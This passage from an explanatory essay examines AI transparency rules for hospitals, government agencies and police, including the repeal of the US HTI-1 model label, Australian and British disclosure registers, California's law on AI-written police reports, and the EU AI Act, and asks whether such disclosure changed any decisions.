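With invented values, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4%, or 24 tools in 1,000. A regulator who only counted published reports would report 80% compliance. Decisions about those 24 tools might still justify the rule if some kept a dangerous product away from patients. A rule can also work before anyone reads a report, because a vendor that must publish its error rate for children may improve the product first. But the vendor has little reason to do this unless it expects someone to read the report.

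### The label on hospital software

The American rule on predictive tools in medical-record software set out in detail what vendors had to disclose. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes, so a vendor without it would lose customers.

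Since 2012, the office, later renamed ASTP/ONC, had required decision-support software to show basic facts such as the source of a medical recommendation. On 1 January 2025, it replaced this requirement with the much longer list of 31 facts. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, gives examples, including what the tool should not be used for, which data the developer trained and tested it on, and whether it uses facts about a patient's background or social circumstances. Vendors had to describe all this in plain language, on the screen or behind a click or link.

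Hospitals could have learned from a complete label that Epic's original sepsis alert used antibiotics as an input. Other flaws would have been harder to recognise. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often had less access to care and therefore cost less. A label could have shown that the algorithm predicted spending, but a buyer would still have had to realise why this was a problem.

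The same letter describes a program in San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could book two people into one slot. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. A label written before the sale might not have included this harm, because it came from how the clinics used the predictions. To detect it, the clinics would have needed data on who was actually double-booked.

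The rule also had gaps. It mainly covered tools that came with the record software, so it usually would not have applied to a scan-reading network that a hospital bought separately. It set no minimum accuracy, and it let vendors mark some facts, such as the results of outside tests, as unavailable. A vendor could therefore comply fully and still tell a hospital little about how well a product worked.

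### Why the government repealed it

In December 2025, less than a year after the label took effect, the government proposed to scrap it. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 requirements. The final rule of October 2026 removed 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The office kept the basic privacy and security requirements but repealed the label. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the label had opposed the repeal.

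The repeal takes effect on 28 December. It ends both the label requirement and vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including the risk that a model becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC mainly argued that doctors did not use the labels. It said in its proposal that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use them, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also doubted that the labels had improved care. The trade publication Healthcare Dive quoted the office as saying there was no public evidence that they had led hospitals to remove bad algorithms or test tools on local data.

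The office is probably right about doctors. A doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to read about training data, and the American Medical Association's survey suggests that physicians would rather have a trusted body check the tool. But a label can be useful even if few people read it. If a ten-person committee at a hospital with 1,000 clinicians reads the label before buying the software, the label may affect the care of every patient. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters argued that the real readers were the teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety.

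California's Attorney General, who wrote the state's letter, had some evidence that hospitals needed the information. In August 2022 the office began asking hospitals about the decision-making software they bought. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and they generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began more than two years before the labels did, so it is weak evidence that the labels solved the problem.

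The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People who join such a group probably care about transparency more than most, and they can call it important in a survey without having to act on it. Thirty-six health systems used the coalition's own version of a model card, which is better evidence of demand, although it also suggests that some hospitals could get documentation without the federal rule.

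ONC also argued that the labels burdened some companies and not others, since technology firms outside the certification programme did not have to supply them. This is a fair complaint, but extending the requirement to those firms would have addressed it just as well as repealing it did. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says that lower barriers will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention the label.

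The burden looks modest when spread over the country. The government expects the whole rule to save $108.1 million a year. Divided among roughly 6,000 American hospitals, this comes to:

$108,100,000 ÷ 6,000 = about $18,000 per hospital per year

Even this average overstates the cost of the labels, because it covers everything the rule removes or revises, but the burden on small vendors is heavier than average.

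ONC also justified the repeal by saying that the Food and Drug Administration and a federal rule against discrimination are responsible for the safety of algorithms. Neither fully replaces the label. Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA does not review many of the decision-support tools in record software. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in the tools they use. To do that, they need to know what goes into a tool, and the label was one way to find out. After the repeal, hospitals still have this duty, but vendors no longer have to supply the information.

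### What nobody measured

Neither the label's supporters nor the government can show whether it helped patients. Medical record software can log every click, so vendors could have counted how often people opened the labels and whether those people were doctors or members of a purchasing committee. The rule did not set up a national count. Nobody checked a sample of labels against the products either, though there was reason to. According to the California letter, Texas had settled with a developer of medical AI over false claims about its products.

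The most important missing figure is how many hospitals rejected a tool, tested it more carefully or switched it off after reading its label. If almost none had done so after two years, ONC was right to call the label a failure. But if even 50 hospitals had dropped a harmful product, the repeal would look much worse. A survey of purchasing committees could have produced a rough estimate.

Comparing hospitals before and after January 2025 would not have shown whether the label led them to test their predictive models more often. Testing already seemed to be increasing between 2023 and 2024, so a further rise in 2025 could have happened without the label. The requirement also applied to all certified vendors at once, which left no similar group without labels for comparison. The repeal may allow a better comparison, since some hospitals will demand the 31 facts in their contracts and others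 will not. But the hospitals that demand them will probably be more careful in other ways too.

### Public statements in Australia and Britain

Governments have also told their own departments to disclose how they use AI. Since 2024 most Australian federal bodies have had to publish a statement on the subject, in plain language, on their websites. In Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, researchers searched the websites of the bodies covered by the policy in November 2025. They found 101 statements and 72 bodies without one:

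101 ÷ (101 + 72) = 58%

More than a year after the policy came out, over four in ten bodies therefore appeared not to have met the basic duty. The search may have missed a few statements with unusual titles or in obscure places, but a member of the public would probably have missed them too.

The statements were short, with a median of 498 words, about a ninth as long as the privacy policies of popular phone apps. They were still hard to read, and a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences rated the typical statement at university level. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5, judge the statements against the government's guidance on plain language, and none passed the test for simple words. A human checked only ten of these judgements. Other government documents did almost as badly, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

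Pan and colleagues then sorted the contents by topic. Every statement covered compliance with regulations, often at length, but only 74% mentioned effects on the public. Agencies dealing with vulnerable people tended to say what they did not use AI for, and stressed that humans made the final decisions. Few explained how the humans checked the software or how often they overruled it, so someone whose benefit claim had failed could not tell from the statement whether the person involved had time to read the file.

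The definition of AI also excluded some automated systems. The tax office, for example, did not count analytics that follow fixed rules. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could use machine learning to find patterns in past cases, write the patterns down as fixed rules and leave those rules out of its statement. Australia's notorious Robodebt scheme would probably have been outside the definition too, because it relied on simple averages of annual income. From 2015 it used these averages to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, often unlawfully.

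Britain has a public register instead of separate statements. Each entry describes an algorithmic tool, its purpose, its data and the human role in its decisions. In February 2024 the government announced that the register, previously voluntary, would become compulsory for central departments. In November the *Guardian* reported that no department had added an entry since the announcement. A batch of entries followed in December. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 entries in January 2025, and the register has since grown.

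The British register was incomplete, but it is hard to tell by how much because nobody had a full list of the tools that belonged on it. The National Audit Office found in a 2023 survey that 37% of 87 government bodies were already using AI, but some of those uses did not affect the public and so did not need an entry. New York City has a similar problem with its law requiring employers to publish bias audits of hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found 18 published audits. They could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

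The British duty also leaves out most of the institutions that people worry about, because it applies to central departments. Police forces and schools can publish entries voluntarily, and a few forces have. Neither the British nor the Australian records show whether anyone read them and then challenged a decision or cancelled a contract.

### What vendors tell public buyers

American cities and counties tried to get information before they bought the software. In 2023 a group of them formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. The coalition wrote a 23-question form for vendors, called the AI FactSheet. No law requires vendors to fill it in, but they generally have to do so to join the coalition or sell to its members.

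*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers used a published scoring guide to score each form from 1 to 3 on several topics. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

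Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. Most of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without a number. Vendors that did give numbers often said only that the numbers came from internal tests, and none of these vendors had tested its product on public data that a buyer could also use.

One vendor reported 90% accuracy from internal testing. An invented case shows how little that may tell a buyer. Suppose a vendor tests a chatbot on 200 questions. It answers all 120 questions about opening hours correctly, but only 60 of the 80 about housing benefit:

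All questions: (120 + 60) ÷ 200 = 90%

Housing benefit: 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

The 90% figure is true, but a housing office whose callers mostly ask about benefits should expect closer to 75%. The office could work this out only if the vendor described the test.

The interviews help explain why the answers were weak. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list, which vendors treat as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried about competitors and legal risk, and many buyers did not press them for technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming". The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate.

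Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that people review every result, a city can ask who those people are, how long they take and how often they disagree with the software. One official described a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers had volunteered in the coalition, which gave them good access but may have made them sympathetic to its aims. They did not track whether the quality of vendors' answers affected who won contracts, so the forms' effect on adoption remains unknown.

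### California's law on AI-written police reports

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, gives information to people with a strong reason to use it. An officer who uses AI to write any part of an official report must disclose this in the report, name the program, and sign the report to confirm that the facts are correct. The police must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, and a record of who used the software and which recordings it worked from.

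A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can compare it with the signed report and the recording. The required wording also lets people count AI-written reports with a text search, as in Palm Beach County. Utah passed a weaker law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification but does not make police keep the draft.

Axon originally designed Draft One not to store drafts, which conflicts with the California law. Californian police can therefore use the product lawfully only if Axon saves the first draft or they find another way to keep it. It is much less clear whether the law has changed the product in other states, where police may still prefer not to have the drafts. There is no reliable public count of Californian departments that stopped using Draft One, or decided against it, because of the law.

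SB 524 does at least make it possible to measure overreliance in real police work, which almost no other rule does. Suppose an auditor compares 100 drafts with the recordings and finds 40 errors, of which officers corrected 34. The share of errors that officers accepted would be:

6 ÷ 40 = 15%

A police chief could compare this error rate with the rate in reports officers write themselves, and a court could use it to decide how much weight to give AI-assisted reports. But the law does not require such an audit. If nobody does one, the drafts will matter mainly in cases where the defendant has a lawyer with time to read them.

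### City surveillance ordinances

In several American cities, surveillance ordinances require the police to publish a report on a technology's purpose, cost and risks, and to get the elected council's approval before buying or using the technology. The report therefore goes to people who have the power to act on it and must vote, although they might not read it carefully.

City staff don't always know what they are supposed to disclose. In their 2019 paper *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and similar rules in five other cities. They found notable cases in which staff did not recognise that a surveillance technology relied on algorithms or machine learning. A purchasing officer may, for instance, mistake a licence-plate reader for an ordinary camera. If staff describe it that way, the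 council won't know to ask about its error rate.

New York City requires its police to publish policies on surveillance technology but does not require the council to approve them. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police found that the department had largely complied with the letter of the law. But many of the policies used boilerplate, and some covered several technologies, so a resident could not easily find out what a particular technology did.

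In 2023 San Diego's privacy board recommended against a police plan to put cameras and licence-plate readers on streetlights, but the city council approved the plan anyway. The following year the council loosened the ordinance requiring such reviews, after officials complained about the work of reviewing so many technologies. Supporters of the cameras could argue that the process worked as intended, because elected politicians heard the objections and decided that the cameras were worth it.

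Police may get around a city's restrictions on a technology. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin restricted it in 2020. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in both cities had since asked officers elsewhere to run searches for them, at least five times in San Francisco and 13 in Austin. These are small numbers for large cities, so the restrictions probably reduced use considerably. But because they limited use directly, we can learn little from them about the effect of disclosure alone.

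### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most ambitious transparency requirements for these sectors, but most have not taken effect. Its strictest duties, which cover uses classed as high-risk, were due to apply from August 2026 for most such uses and a year later for products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

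| Sector | Main high-risk uses | New starting date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | August 2028 |
| Emergency care | Deciding which patients or callers get help first | December 2027 |
| Police | Judging evidence or the risk of reoffending; identifying people by their faces | December 2027 |
| Schools | Admissions, marking and watching for cheating in tests | December 2027 |
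| Transport | Safety systems for managing road traffic | December 2027 |

The Act mostly leaves driverless cars to the EU's separate laws on vehicles.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to write detailed technical documentation for regulators and build systems that keep logs. They must also give buyers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The instructions must be good enough for a buyer to interpret the system's output and use it properly. A developer could probably meet this requirement for a neural network with careful testing and clear guidance, since the model itself doesn't have to be interpretable.

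Public bodies will have to register many of their high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries on policing will be in a section the public can't see. People will have a right to be told when a high-risk system on the Act's main list helps make a decision about them. If the decision seriously affects them, they can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. A pupil could use this right to challenge a grade, but a patient whose scan was read by AI in a medical device usually could not use it, because medical devices are on a different list.

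Some simpler duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose it. Makers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, though older systems got extra time. Patients must therefore be able to tell that a hospital's chatbot is AI, but these duties don't require a radiologist to tell them that a network helped to read an X-ray.

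The Act's bans took effect earlier, in February 2025. They cover software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality or characteristics, and most software that claims to read emotions in schools. A school that gave up such software would be obeying a ban, so its decision would not show that transparency affects adoption. No one can observe the effects of the high-risk duties until they apply, and even then older systems in public bodies will have until 2030 to comply.

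### Disclosure laws with measured effects

No study isolates the effect of any of these AI rules on adoption or on what happens to people. Researchers have tested disclosure laws in other fields, however, and the results give reason not to assume that such rules either succeed or fail.

In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. The grades were easy to understand, and customers saw them as they were deciding where to eat. Food poisoning then fell, but probably because a salmonella outbreak had ended. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20% compared with the rest of California, and for years this was a favourite example of successful disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit southern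 California shortly before the grading began, and that illness then fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

Publishing outcome data can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues compared the two states with the rest of the country and found that surgeons and hospitals had become more likely to choose healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse overall. The published rates adjusted only imperfectly for how ill patients were. An AI vendor required to publish its error rate could similarly steer its product towards hospitals with easy cases.

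Both groups of researchers could look for an effect because they had health records from before the law and from places without it. A government could set up a similar comparison for AI by requiring labels from a randomly chosen half of vendors at first and from the rest two years later. If hospitals also reported which tools they had considered, rejected and switched off, researchers could compare the two sets of vendors and find out whether the labels had changed any decisions.
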